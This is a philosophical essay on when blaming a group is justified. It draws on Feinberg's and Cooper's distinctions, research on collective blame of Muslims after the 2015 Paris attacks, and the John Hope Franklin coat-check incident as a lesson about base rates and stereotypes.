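# When It Is Reasonable to Blame a Group: From Guilt by Association to Collective Action

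## What it means to blame a group, and how membership could matter

Collective responsibility is the responsibility of a group for some harm or wrong. People often hold nations responsible for wars, companies for accidents, and the followers of a religion for an attack that a few of them carried out. Philosophers disagree about whether such judgments are ever literally true and, if they are, what follows for the individuals in the group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), early writers asked whether the German people as a whole were responsible for Nazi crimes, and the My Lai killings in Vietnam and a run of corporate scandals later shaped much of the work of the 1970s and 1980s. Some philosophers reject the idea entirely. One is Lewis, who thought it especially certain, in *Collective Responsibility* (1948), that nobody can be responsible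 for another person's conduct. Most of those who defend the idea apply it only to groups with some organisation. The debate is harder to settle partly because a sentence about a group can mean more than one thing.

### One sentence, two readings

"The fans wrecked the train" can be read in two ways. Read distributively, it means that each fan did some of the damage, such as slashing a seat or breaking a window. Read collectively, it means that the fans wrecked the train as a group, and it leaves open what any particular fan did. If one fan slept through the whole journey, the distributive reading is false, but the collective reading can still be true.

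In *Collective Responsibility* (1968), which shares its title with Lewis's article, Cooper explained the difference with a stamp collection and a stew. A stamp collection is old because each stamp in it is old, so Cooper calls the predicate "divisible". A stew can be delicious without containing a single delicious ingredient, so there the predicate is "indivisible". Cooper thinks blame can work either way. A schoolmaster who says that the Third Form gave him his grey hair may simply mean Johnny, Mike and Charlie, while a captain who blames the team for its lack of guts may not have any player in mind.

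In everyday speech, people also use a group's name more loosely, to refer to a few culprits who belong to it. Cooper imagines someone who declares that Patagonia is responsible for much of the world's misery but who, when pressed, means three Patagonian industrialists behind a shortage of penicillin. This usage is harmless as long as everybody understands it, but speakers may not be clear about it themselves. Smiley points out in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs* that people who think they are blaming a group may really be blaming the members they take to be representative, or blaming every member simply for belonging.

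### What blame is, and what it is not

Much current thinking about blame goes back to Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson observed that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt just as much as if he does it out of contempt, but only the contempt calls for full resentment. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are among what he called the reactive attitudes, which are responses to the good or ill will that people show one another. Excuses such as "he didn't know" and "he was pushed" clear someone of a particular injury without denying that he is a responsible agent, while "he's only a child" casts doubt on whether he is a suitable target of resentment at all.

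Philosophers still dispute whether blame is fundamentally an emotion, a judgment, a desire that the person had acted differently, or a kind of protest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) covers all four views. A rough definition is enough for questions about groups. To blame is to hold someone answerable for a wrong, typically with resentment or, on another's behalf, indignation. Most theorists agree that the target must be able to weigh reasons and decide, and must have had control over the act. Innocent ignorance is usually an excuse. The blamer also needs good enough evidence. These conditions apply to each person separately, which is why the sleeping fan has an excuse that the fan with the knife lacks.

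People also use "blame" just to say what caused something, as when a hurricane is "to blame" for a ruined harbour or a cat for a broken vase. Prediction is different from blame too. An insurer who charges a teenage driver more is forecasting risk without accusing anyone, and people can have good reason to protect themselves from a dangerous person who is too disturbed to deserve blame.

Liability means having to bear the cost of a wrong, and it can fall on people who did nothing wrong. In a 1968 article (translated into Russian as *Коллективная ответственность*, 2025), the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that liability can pass from one person to another but guilt cannot. He described a company that insures an employer against the dishonesty of a new employee. The employee embezzles and vanishes, and the insurer pays even though all the fault is the employee's. Employers likewise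 pay for injuries that their staff cause, sometimes even against orders, partly because employers have more money and partly because the rule makes them more careful about whom they give dangerous work.

Duties to repair, which philosophers call forward-looking responsibility, may fall on whoever is best able to mend a harm or prevent the next one, including people who had no part in causing it. For example, a citizen may have to pay taxes that compensate the victims of a former government. Whether that citizen deserves anyone's indignation is a separate question, though it is easy to mistake the duty to pay for an accusation.

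### From one member to another

People often reason that one X did it, so the Xs did it, so this other X is to blame. The first step is a fallacy of composition, which assumes that what is true of a part is true of the whole, as if one old stamp made a whole collection old. The second is a fallacy of division, which assumes that what is true of the whole is true of each part, as if the flour in a delicious stew had to be delicious. The errors are easy to miss because "the Xs did it" can be read in two ways. People accept "The fans wrecked the train" in the loose use once a few fans have done it, but someone can then read it distributively, as a claim about every fan, and blame one who was asleep.

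Fixing one step does not fix the other. Suppose the fans belong to a club whose committee voted to wreck the train. It is then fair to say that the club did it. Peter French, an American philosopher who has defended blaming organisations, nevertheless denied that blame for an organisation automatically extends to its members. He thought that many members may deserve plenty of blame, but that this has to be shown separately.

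Cooper went further and described a group that is at fault even though none of its members are. A tennis club closes down. The committee tried, members paid their subscriptions promptly, and everyone made an effort to be friendly, but the socials were miserable and the club had no spirit. The speaker in Cooper's example blames the club but none of its members. The example shows that something can be true of a group without being true of any member, but it is less clear that the club is to blame. Cooper admits that the club may have been unable to avoid closing, and holds that falling below the standard of most clubs is enough for blame. That sounds closer to grading the club poorly, and many philosophers who write about blame want to distinguish blaming from grading.

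One member's wrongdoing justifies blaming another only if something besides a shared group name connects the other member to the wrong. Sometimes nothing does, and the blame is then guilt by association, which means blaming a person or group solely for a tie to someone who did wrong.

Membership sometimes matters as evidence, since it may raise the probability that a person took part or has the same fault. Even when this evidence is sound, it only points to some other ground for blame and is not itself something to resent. People who took part are to blame for doing so, but being a likely suspect does not make someone who didn't take part any guiltier.

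An agential link connects a group's members through action, either because they act together or because they act through an organisation that decides for them. Belonging to such a group can involve conduct, such as helping, voting, giving orders or carrying them out, and a person can be held responsible for conduct.

### Crowds and organisations

Whether an agential link is available depends largely on the kind of group. French contrasted aggregates with conglomerates. He described an aggregate as "merely a collection of people". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* gives as examples the crowd that forms at a car accident and the veterans of the Korean War, who have a trait in common but no shared way of making decisions. A conglomerate is an organisation whose identity is more than the list of its members, so it can survive the gradual loss of them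 all. French looked for procedures for choosing a course of action, standards of conduct that the group enforces on its members, and defined roles that carry powers. Blaming an aggregate amounts to blaming the individuals in it, but a conglomerate may be able to bear blame itself if it is enough of an agent to have goals, form a view of the facts and act on them.

Many groups fall between the two. The American philosopher Virginia Held described three pedestrians who find a man trapped in a collapsed building, bleeding from the leg and in need of a tourniquet. They cannot agree on what to do, or even on how to decide, and nobody does anything. Held blames the three as a group for failing to organise themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that one sensible person would have been enough, so all the blame falls on the three as individuals. That seems right for a tourniquet,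 but it is less obviously right when a rescue needs several people.

Rioters are another awkward case because they have no committee and no division of tasks. The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela nevertheless held that they typically act as members of a collective, though not on its behalf. On this view, a mob can be responsible when some members do the damage and others make it easier or fail to stop it. The train fits this description if some of the fans kept the guard out while their friends slashed the seats, but the view does not obviously apply to the sleeper.

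### Feinberg's four kinds of group liability

Feinberg sorted the ways in which a whole group can come to answer for a harm by asking where the fault lies.

| Kind of liability | Example | Whose fault it is |
|---|---|---|
| Without fault | Medieval neighbours who stand surety for one another pay a fine when an offender among them fails to appear | The offender's alone |
| With a fault that all share but that need not contribute to the harm | Many guests drink and drive home; one of them hits a pedestrian | Every drinking driver's, though only one driver's fault injures anybody |
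| With a contributory fault in every member | A thousand strong swimmers on a beach let a man drown | Every swimmer's |
| With a collective fault that does not distribute | A carful of train passengers lets the outlaw Jesse James rob them | The group's, and no passenger's |

Feinberg had some respect for the surety system. It kept order when there was no professional police force, everyone knew the rules in advance, and neighbours who worked side by side in the fields could keep an eye on each other. Modern life rarely meets those conditions, and even where it does, the neighbours share only the liability to pay the fine.

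The drunk drivers come closer to sharing blame. Feinberg wrote that the one who hits the pedestrian is guilty of more than the others but not necessarily more guilty. Courts have to let the lucky drivers go because they cannot test what each would have done in other circumstances, but private people may reproach those drivers as severely as the one who hit the pedestrian. That reproach is for each driver's own drunken driving, so a guest at the same party who stayed sober shares none of it.

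Cases in which every member of a group is at fault vary widely. Each swimmer could have saved the drowning man, so each is open to reproach. In a bank robbery, people contribute in different ways. Two friends carry out the plan, another approves it, another lends a gun, another drives, and an uncle shelters them afterwards. Feinberg added an acquaintance who sees the bulging pockets outside the bank and walks on because he would rather not get involved. The acquaintance is not legally liable, but Feinberg thought him a sort of moral accessory. Feinberg's extension of the idea to customs is more debatable. He supposed that 99 per cent of white people in the American South had wholly approved of its racial order, exempted only outcasts, and took a person's respectability and material comfort as evidence that he was not one. The percentage was a guess, and Feinberg was inferring a person's fault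 from his circumstances, whereas everybody on the beach could see who failed to help.

Feinberg's train robbery example has drawn the most argument. Chant (2014), in *The SANE Approach to Real Collective Responsibility*, takes Feinberg to excuse each passenger because none could have stopped the robbery, although the group could have. Chant objects that a group can do only what its members can do, so if the passengers together could have overpowered the robber, each of them could have done his or her part. The objection looks sound against that argument, but Feinberg's own reason for excusing the passengers was that one or two might have been hurt in the rush, and nobody can demand heroism of ordinary travellers. The objection therefore doesn't show that the individual passengers were at fault. It is harder to show that the group was guilty. The passengers were an aggregate, and Feinberg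 placed the fault in their lack of organisation. This explains why the robbery succeeded, but it doesn't make clear whom anyone should resent.

### Four ways to act in a group's interest

People who blame a group often add that its members were acting "in the group's interest", which can mean at least four things. Suppose a street of shopkeepers loses trade to a newcomer with a stall.

1. The group gains from what some members do. Two shopkeepers burn the stall in a private quarrel, and takings rise along the whole street.
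2. Each member pursues a private gain that coincides with the others'. Every shopkeeper separately refuses to supply the newcomer, because each wants one rival fewer.
3. A member acts for the group's sake on his own initiative. One shopkeeper burns the stall "for the street", and nobody asked him to.
4. The members act on a common plan or a group decision. The shopkeepers agree on the fire between them, or their association votes for it.

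In the private quarrel, the other shopkeepers benefit from the fire, but the philosopher Janna Thompson has insisted that benefiting from a harm is not the same as causing it. Linda Radzik, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds instead that present members of a group can be responsible for a past injustice if they benefit from it. Thompson's distinction seems the better guide to blame for the fire itself, though shopkeepers who later exploit the newcomer's ruin may be to blame for doing so.

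In the case of the separate refusals, everyone has done something that can be judged, but each refusal is that person's own act and may be innocent by itself. The case of the lone arsonist raises the question of whether he had authority to act for the others. One person's act can bind others when they have empowered him to act for them, but his wanting to help them is not enough.

Unlike the other senses of a group, a common plan gives a reason to blame each planner. On the American philosopher Michael Bratman's influential account, people share an intention when each intends that they act together, through each other's intentions and compatible plans, and all of this is common knowledge among them. Sharing a plan does not by itself make the planners a separate agent that could also be blamed, as the association might be for its vote. A shopkeeper who voted against the fire is also in a different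 position from one who lit it. Nine cases test which of the four senses supports blame, and of whom. The first is a religion of more than a billion people who have never made a decision together.

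## Muslims blamed for the 2015 Paris attacks: guilt by association

In November 2015, members of the Islamic State, a jihadist organisation that then ruled parts of Syria and Iraq, killed 130 people in Paris. Over the next few weeks, Bruneau, Kteily and Falk asked 193 non-Muslim Americans how responsible "Muslims in general" were for the attacks (*Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims*, 2018). The average answer was 35.65 on a slider from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very much).

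The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread, was 34.84. That is large for a scale that stops at zero, so the average is probably not what a typical participant thought. Some people will have left the slider near zero while others pushed it most of the way. The question is also ambiguous. Moving the slider a third of the way could mean that every Muslim is slightly guilty, that a third of them are accomplices, or that something in the religion helped to cause the attacks. A participant who meant the last of these may not have been blaming any ordinary believer.

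People who gave higher blame ratings tended to be more hostile to Muslims, whatever they meant by blame. Blame correlated with prejudice against Muslims at 0.73 (1 would be a perfect correlation) and with agreeing that words such as "savage" describe them at 0.71. It also correlated with support for policies such as a ban on new mosques (0.68) and with signing petitions, for example to keep Muslim refugees out of the United States (0.56). We can't tell from these correlations whether blaming Muslims makes people hostile or hostile people are quicker to blame.

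Psychologists worry that this kind of blame can license vicarious retribution, which is revenge on members of a group who had no part in the offence. Hate crimes against American Muslims rise after attacks by Muslim extremists. In 2012 Wade Page, a white supremacist, killed six Sikhs at a temple because he took them for Muslims. Terrorists reason in much the same way. The Tsarnaev brothers cited the American military's treatment of Muslims abroad as their reason for bombing the Boston Marathon in 2013, which killed three civilians who had no direct part in that treatment.

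### A double standard, and what happens when people notice it

Bruneau and colleagues then tested ways to reduce the blame in what they called an intervention tournament. They had 1,765 people watch one of eight short videos made to improve attitudes to Muslims, a hostile video, or nothing. Only one of the eight clearly lowered blame, a two-minute Al Jazeera interview in which Linda Sarsour, a Muslim American, pointed out that people blame all Muslims for Muslim extremists but not all Christians for Christian ones. Neither photographs of Muslim life around the world nor a comedian's attack on media bias made a measurable difference. The hostile video, in which a Syrian-born woman called Islam backward and violent, raised blame by about ten points.

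With so many comparisons, one video might have come out ahead by luck, so the researchers repeated the test with 582 new participants and got almost the same result. They also asked a separate group to predict how well the winning video would work, and that group predicted a much smaller effect than it had.

Because a video contains many things besides its argument, the researchers built a short exercise to isolate the double standard. Participants first rated how responsible they personally, and white Americans in general, were for three massacres by white men. One was Dylann Roof's murder of nine Black worshippers in a Charleston church in 2015, for which Roof cited his white identity as a motive. Participants then rated how responsible individual Muslims, such as Ahmad, a bank teller in Jordan, were for an attack by Muslim extremists, and finally how responsible Muslims in general were.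 A later version also asked about mainstream Christians and the Ku Klux Klan, the American white supremacist movement.

The table shows the average blame assigned to Muslims in general. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| What participants did | Blame without it | Blame with it | Effect size |
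|---|---|---|---|
| Watched the Sarsour interview | 29.8 | 20.7 | 0.29 |
| Watched it, in the repeat test | 29.9 | 20.5 | 0.31 |
| Did the exercise | 35.5 | 17.8 | 0.47 |
| Did the version with Christians and the Klan | 34.1 | 11.7 | 0.78 |
| Did that version and reflected on their own bias | 34.1 | 9.3 | 0.97 |

People who did the exercise were also less willing to sign anti-Muslim petitions (an effect of 0.26). In Spain, *A collective blame hypocrisy intervention enduringly reduces hostility towards Muslims* (Bruneau, Kteily and Urbiola, 2020) tested a version of the exercise in a preregistered study and found that blame and hostility were still lower than in a control group a month later and again after a year. Some people may have left the slider near zero because they had just put it there several times, which could account for part of the drop in ratings. But that doesn't easily explain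 the petition result, and it explains the lasting effects in Spain even less well.

The most quoted number from Spain should be treated with more caution. According to Berger (2019), in *A simple intervention enduringly reduces anti-Muslim sentiment*, the control group's blame averaged about 40 and the exercise group's about 10. But Berger describes the control group as rating all Muslims, and the exercise group as rating "Fatima and others like her", after reading about a Muslim woman who owned a bakery in Paris. If those were the questions asked, some of the gap comes from the wording. In the American study, too, people who did the first version of the exercise blamed individual Muslims less (8.65 points) than Muslims in general (17.78).

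The double standard seems to be common. ISPU's *A Simple Intervention Reduces Anti-Muslim Sentiment* (2021) draws on five years of research in the United States and Europe, and reports that people blamed Muslims for attacks by Muslim extremists nearly four times as much as they blamed white people for attacks by white supremacists. It is less clear whether a brief exercise can do much about this outside a survey. Reynolds, writing for the British Psychological Society, doubted that one minute could undo a lifetime of social conditioning. Bruneau and Kteily also worked on both the American and the Spanish experiments, so the two sets of results are not independent.

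### Two ways to be consistent

Someone who blames all Muslims for the Paris attacks but not all white people for the Charleston shooting needs a reason for treating the two cases differently. Without one, they have to change at least one of the judgments, but changing either would make them consistent. The participants could have decided that white people, themselves included, were to blame for Roof's attack, but almost none did. In the first version of the exercise, they blamed themselves 9.73 out of 100 on average, and blamed white Americans the same amount.

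The order of the questions probably helped. Bruneau and colleagues suspected that people who had already said they blamed Muslims might feel trapped and defend that answer, though they did not test this. But participants had a better reason to lower their blame of Muslims than wanting to look consistent. A white participant knows that Roof did not consult her, that she did not help him and that she could not have stopped him. Fatima knows the same about the men who attacked Paris. These facts excuse them both, and they would excuse Fatima even if nobody had drawn the comparison.

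The comparison might also be unfair because Islam has teachings, while being white does not commit anyone to a belief, so perhaps a religion can share the blame for what its believers do. The version of the exercise with Christians and the Klan partly meets this objection, since Christianity has teachings too. Participants gave mainstream Christians only 11.38 points for the Klan's actions, and their blame of Muslims then fell to about the same level. A critic could still reply that violent ideas have more support among Muslims than among Christians. That claim is about how many people hold an opinion, and if it were true, it would be a reason to blame those people.

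In *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, Alam and Gill (2026) similarly distinguish between blaming a whole group for what a few members did and blaming a group for beliefs or conduct that the blamer thinks are widespread in it. They call only the first "collective blame." Someone who blames a group in the second way may be mistaken about how common the conduct is, but is at least blaming people for something they are thought to have done.

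Alam and Gill also offer a new reading of the exercise. They suggest that it makes people doubt their standing to blame, meaning their right to criticise others given their own record. A white participant may remember that white people have committed massacres too, and so feel in no position to condemn Muslims as a whole. This may well be what people think, but it would be a strange reason to stop condemning Muslims. If Roof's crime costs other white people their right to criticise, then it counts against them just because they are white, which is the kind of inference the exercise is supposed to discredit. Elsewhere in the article, Alam and Gill suggest that participants stop judging a whole group's character by a few of its members. That seems the sounder lesson, although we can't tell from the experiments which one participants learned.

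### Why a billion people can look like one body

Psychologists call the degree to which a set of people seems to be a single, coherent thing "entitativity". Sherman and Percy (2010), in *The Psychology of Collective Responsibility*, point out that we normally expect a person, but not a group, to be unified in this way. If Jake from the football team is slow to warm up in relationships and later becomes clingy, nobody concludes that the team is like that. But when a group seems unified, people see its members as more interchangeable and are more willing to hold the whole group responsible for what one member does.

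Two further beliefs seem to lead people who see a group as unified to blame its members. *Linking Group Entitativity and Perceivers' Implicit Theories to Collective Blame* reports experiments in which people who saw a group as tight-knit were more likely to infer that other members had indirectly caused the act and that they shared the wrongdoer's character. A third possible belief is that the others failed to prevent it. The psychologists Brian Lickel, Toni Schmader and David Hamilton studied whom people held responsible, besides the two killers, for the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School in Colorado. They linked these judgments to how unified a group seemed and to the belief that its members had either encouraged the killers or failed to stop them. Such beliefs are sometimes right, since a parent or close friend may have had a chance to notice something. But people can go wrong when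 they assume there was such a chance because the group seems unified.

Work by the psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young shows how little it takes to create that impression. They had 18 people rate 20 groups, including the US Navy, Burger King and all Twitter users. The more a group seemed to have a mind of its own, able to plan and intend, the less mind people saw in its average member, and the more responsible they held that member for what the group did. This is odd, because someone with less of a mind of their own would ordinarily have more of an excuse.

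The sample was tiny, but Waytz and Young found the same pattern when they varied the descriptions themselves. In one experiment, 62 people read about student clubs. Half of them read, for instance, about a drama club whose members all came from the same town in Michigan, lived in the same house and had recently performed together. The rest read about a club whose members came from all over the world. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the members' responsibility for their club's actions at 4.49 for close-knit clubs and 3.38 for loose ones. People also judged a shoal of fish more responsible for its actions when the fish were the same size and swam together.

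To be an agent, though, a club needs a way of making decisions, and coming from one town doesn't give it one. Similarity and closeness make a group look like an agent, whether or not it is one. From far enough away, a billion Muslims who have never decided anything together may look more unified than a company with a board, and people who act on that impression will blame the wrong group.

How unified Muslims seem to people also depends on how people already feel about them. Adelman, Yogeeswaran and Lickel (2019), in *They're All the Same, Sometimes*, found that people who liked Muslims saw them as less unified after a Muslim had done something bad and more unified after a Muslim had done something good. People who disliked Muslims showed the reverse pattern, though more weakly. So perceived unity is partly a cause of collective blame and partly a result of wanting to credit or blame the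 group.

Naming the parts of a group, which may seem an obvious remedy, can increase the blame placed on the whole group. *Where the Blame Lies* reports five preregistered experiments with 3,335 adults on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, racial tension in the United States and the gender pay gap. People put more of the blame on a side when the researchers described it by its subgroups. Alam and Gill describe Israelis who were asked to divide up the blame for the lack of a solution to the conflict. These participants gave Israel a larger share when the list split it into right, centre and left blocs but left "the Palestinians" whole. Most of the increase went to the right-wing bloc, so Alam and Gill think that naming subgroups might draw blame away from everyone else. For Paris, listing "the Islamic State" next to "other Muslims" could therefore help, but a longer list of Muslim factions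 might just raise the total blame on Muslims. Because these ratings change with how the list is divided, they are poor evidence of how much blame anyone deserves.

### Killing in a group's name

People can reach a correct judgment for bad reasons, so none of this proves that blaming Muslims for the attacks is mistaken. The most natural defence of the blame is that the attackers said they were acting for Islam. The Islamic State had proclaimed a caliphate in 2014 and claimed authority over Muslims everywhere.

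But claiming to represent people does not make someone their representative. Like the shopkeeper who burned the stall "for the street", the attackers needed authority from the people they claimed to act for, through a vote, an appointment, a standing role or at least knowing consent. Muslims did not give the Islamic State such authority, just as white Americans did not give it to Roof. Nor did the attackers act for Muslims in the weaker sense of benefiting them, since Muslims suffered the reprisals.

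The Paris attackers, however, belonged to an organisation with leaders and orders, so people can blame that organisation as a group. Some outsiders are also to blame, such as anyone who recruited for the Islamic State, sent it money or taught that such killings were a duty. Someone who cheered the attacks afterwards deserves milder blame, and for approving of murder rather than committing it. All these people are blamed for what they did, so a Muslim who did none of these things is not to blame just because the killers mentioned his religion.

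Someone can accept all this and still criticise Islam, because thinking a doctrine false or dangerous does not require resenting the people brought up in it. The questionnaire Bruneau and colleagues used to measure prejudice had a separate set of questions on secular criticism of Islam. They left those answers out because earlier research had found no link between such criticism and hostile intentions towards Muslims.

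### Policing one's own

Others accept that most Muslims had no part in the attacks but blame them for allowing extremism to grow. In January 2015 the media owner Rupert Murdoch wrote on Twitter that until Muslims destroyed "their growing jihadist cancer they must be held responsible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists harm that a group failed to prevent separately from harm that it caused, and people can be to blame for failing to act, like the swimmers who let a man drown.

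Each of those swimmers saw the man and could have reached him. To blame Fatima or Ahmad in the same way, one would have to show that they knew, or should have known, about the plot and could have done something about it. Some people may have been in that position. A brother who found the weapons and kept quiet would be seriously at fault, but so would a landlord of any religion who did the same. The brother would be at fault because of what he knew, and his faith is irrelevant. The medieval neighbours who stood surety could at least watch one another, but a bank teller in Jordan cannot watch a cell in Paris.

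Muslims as a body can't be blamed for failing to stop the attacks, because a billion people can't form a plan together. Virginia Held blamed three pedestrians jointly for not organising a rescue, but they were standing in the same street and could talk to one another. Smaller bodies can also make decisions, so if a mosque's committee learned that a preacher was recruiting fighters and let him carry on, people may blame the committee.

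Muslims may sometimes be better placed than outsiders to persuade a young man not to join a terrorist group. An imam he respects may have a duty to try, because the imam is able to help. People can ask the imam to take on this responsibility for preventing future attacks without blaming him for the attacks in Paris.

### Chosen company

People choose their friends, so a person's friends are often evidence of what he is like. On this view, it is reasonable to hold his associates against him.

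That is plausible for some ties. We can infer a great deal about someone who joined the Islamic State after it had published films of its murders, and joining is also something he did. The judges at Nuremberg likewise considered whether members of Nazi organisations had joined by choice and knew what the organisation was for. We can infer less from a friendship, since people keep friends for many reasons, including the hope of changing their minds. How much we can infer depends on what the friend knew and why he stayed.

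Most Muslims, like most members of other religions, were born into their faith. Being born into a community is no evidence of what a person thinks of its worst members. Adults can leave, so staying is partly a choice, but people who leave can lose their families. Alam and Gill cite press reports of atheists in the Middle East and North Africa who hide their views for fear of being cast out. Believers who stay most likely do so for prayer, festivals and relatives. It would be bizarre to treat that decision as support for the Islamic State, which the great majority of believers never had any contact with.

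The tie is therefore extremely weak evidence, and people greatly overestimate its strength. Bruneau and colleagues told participants that there had been about 190,000 murders in the United States since the attacks of September 2001 and asked them to guess how many of them Muslim extremists had committed. The average guess was 5,042, and the correct number was 37. Learning the true figures did not change how much participants blamed Muslims in general. The researchers warn that being corrected may have made people defensive. Still, if the blame had rested on an estimate of risk, the true figures would probably have lowered it at least a little. What a sound statistic about a group justifies is a separate question, which arises even for people who blame nobody.

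### What associates learn to hide

One practical argument for penalising association, even when it proves little, is that people will then avoid wrongdoers and perhaps expose them. The writer Katja Grace has argued that the penalty also gives people a reason to conceal wrongdoing. Suppose that people will think less of Alice if her associate Bob turns out to have done something wrong. Alice has a stake in Bob's reputation as soon as others see them together, so by the time she is close enough to notice what he is doing, she already stands to lose if it comes out. The people best placed to report a wrong therefore have a reason to keep it quiet. Grace allows that the practice might be worth having overall, and claims only that this drawback should be taken into account.

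One reply is that people usually forgive an associate who speaks up, so the penalty encourages Alice to report Bob before anybody else does. That seems right when the report clears her. It is less convincing when the two share a circle of friends, because exposing Bob hurts everyone else who was seen with him, and they may punish Alice for it.

The reply fails altogether when the tie is inherited. A woman who reports an extremist at her mosque is still a Muslim, and anyone who blames Muslims in general will blame her too. Her report may even add to the blame, since it gives the public one more case to hold against all Muslims. Collective blame gives her a reason to want the extremist stopped, but also a reason to want it done without the police or the newspapers finding out.

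## A historian mistaken for an attendant: what a stereotype can support

On the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom in 1995, the American historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner for friends at the Cosmos Club in Washington. Franklin was 80 and had been the club's first Black member. As he and his friends walked through the building, a white woman called him over, handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. According to his memoir, *Mirror to America* (2005), he patiently suggested that she try a uniformed attendant, adding that "all of the club attendants were in uniform". Ayee (2015), in *ABC’s of John Hope Franklin*, places the encounter at the entrance, where Franklin had gone to look for late guests.

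The woman guessed from Franklin's race what he was doing at the club, but she wasn't blaming him for anything. In *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, Gendler (2011) writes that nearly all the club's attendants were Black men, while Franklin was still one of very few Black members. A Black man in the lobby was therefore very likely to be an employee, perhaps likely enough to make the woman's assumption rational in spite of his suit. Gendler suggests that, whatever the woman did wrong, she did not neglect the base rate, which is how common something is in a group before anything is known about the individual.

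The lines that Gendler quotes from the memoir give no figures for the staff. In a 2007 talk, which the club published in *Desegregating the Cosmos Club* (Franklin 2010), Franklin said that many distinguished Black men and women had joined since 1962, though he had no idea how many were members at the time. Philosophers have since simplified the story. Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, describes all the other Black men in the club as uniformed attendants. Even if Gendler is right about the proportions, it doesn't follow that the guess was a good one.

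### The base rate and the suit

Gendler first gives an example from a CIA training text. A fighter plane attacks an American aircraft at twilight in an area where 85 per cent of the fighters are Vietnamese and 15 per cent are Cambodian. The American pilot says the fighter was Cambodian, and tests show that he identifies planes correctly 80 per cent of the time. Out of every 100 fighters he meets, he will correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian planes, but he will also call 17 of the 85 Vietnamese planes Cambodian. So only 12 of the 29 planes he calls Cambodian, or 41 per cent, are Cambodian. Most people guess a much higher figure because they forget how rare Cambodian planes are.

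The same arithmetic gives the opposite result at the club. Suppose 90 per cent of the Black men a visitor meets in the lobby are attendants, and one attendant in a hundred is out of uniform, perhaps because his shift has just ended. Members and their guests never wear the uniform.

| Out of 1,000 Black men in the lobby | Attendants | Members and guests |
|---|---|---|
| All | 900 | 100 |
| In uniform | 891 | 0 |
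| In a suit | 9 | 100 |

Of the 109 men in suits, nine are attendants. A visitor who sees a Black man in the lobby and notices nothing else about him should be 90 per cent confident that he works there. If she then notices that he is wearing a suit, her confidence should fall to about 8 per cent, because suits are a hundred times as common among members and guests as among attendants. The pilot's report is far weaker evidence, because the pilot is only four times as likely to say "Cambodian" when the plane is Cambodian as when it is not.

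These numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on them. Even if 99 per cent of the Black men in the lobby worked there, a man in a suit would be slightly more likely to be a member or guest than an attendant. With the original 90 per cent, more than one attendant in nine would have to be out of uniform for the woman's guess to be more likely right than wrong. If Franklin was right that every attendant wore a uniform, she had no reason to think a man in a suit was one.

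So the woman was entitled to expect that many of the Black men she met would be staff, but not to keep that expectation about a man dressed like the other guests. Philosophie.ch (2022) contrasts her with someone who sees Franklin in a staff uniform giving out coats and has heard from a reliable witness that he works there. That person could reasonably believe that he does. The uniform would support the belief for the same reason that its absence counted against it in the woman's case.

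### What a sound generalisation needs

A generalisation about a group has to be true in the form in which somebody uses it. "Most attendants here are Black" doesn't imply "most Black people here are attendants". In a club with 50 attendants, 40 of them Black, and 200 Black members, the first sentence is true, but only one Black person in six is an attendant.

It also has to concern the right reference class, which is the set of cases from which we take the frequency. Franklin was a Black man in the lobby, but he was also 80, wearing a suit and walking about with a party of friends, and each description would give a different probability that he was there to fetch coats. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Nobody keeps statistics on 80-year-old men in suits at the Cosmos Club, but the woman didn't need any to see that his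 age, suit and companions all made it less likely that he was an attendant.

The sample matters too. A visitor who judges the club's Black population by the people she meets at the door will overestimate the share who are staff, because attendants work in the lobby all evening while members only pass through it on their way to dinner. An old sample can also mislead, since a ratio that held in 1962 may have changed by 1995. *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds* (2023) warns that reasoning from past figures to new cases is hard to get right, though it looks trivial beside the moral questions about policy. The paper applies this point to arguments for both affirmative action and racial profiling.

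Finally, anyone who relies on a generalisation must be ready to drop it when an individual turns out not to fit it. The woman at the club failed most plainly on this point. A true generalisation about most of a group allows for exceptions, so someone who ignores the signs of an exception isn't following the statistics.

### How generalisations go wrong

The American journalist Walter Lippmann gave the word "stereotype" its modern sense in 1922. Many psychologists now use it for any belief that links a group with a trait, whether the belief is true or false. In a 2004 article, the philosopher Lawrence Blum used it more narrowly, for false or misleading generalisations that people hold in a way that makes them largely immune to counterevidence. If someone thinks that Black men at the club are staff, and treats each Black member as an exception, meeting more Black members will never change her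 mind. The neutral sense is more useful here because it leaves open whether a stereotype is accurate. But the resistance to evidence that Blum describes is a real fault, and it can make even a true belief a bad one.

Many stereotypes also include no number to check. "Tigers are striped" and "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" are generic sentences, which describe a kind without specifying how many of its members fit the description. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie points out that people accept the sentence about mosquitoes even though fewer than one in a hundred carries the virus. A few cases are enough when a trait is dangerous or striking. Leslie argues that people generalise about one another in the same way, so a handful of attacks can lead someone to accept "Muslims are terrorists", even though almost no Muslims are.

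People tend to infer more from a generic sentence than they require to accept it. In 2010 the psychologists Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman told people about invented animals. Participants accepted a generic sentence saying that the animals had a trait even when far from all of them did, but participants who heard only the generic sentence assumed that nearly every animal had it. An essay from the Prindle Institute draws the hopeful conclusion that explicit reasoning from base rates would weaken the worst stereotypes. Silva (2018), in *A Bayesian explanation of the irrationality of sexist and racist beliefs*, also criticizes such generic beliefs using the ordinary rules of probability, without appealing to morality.

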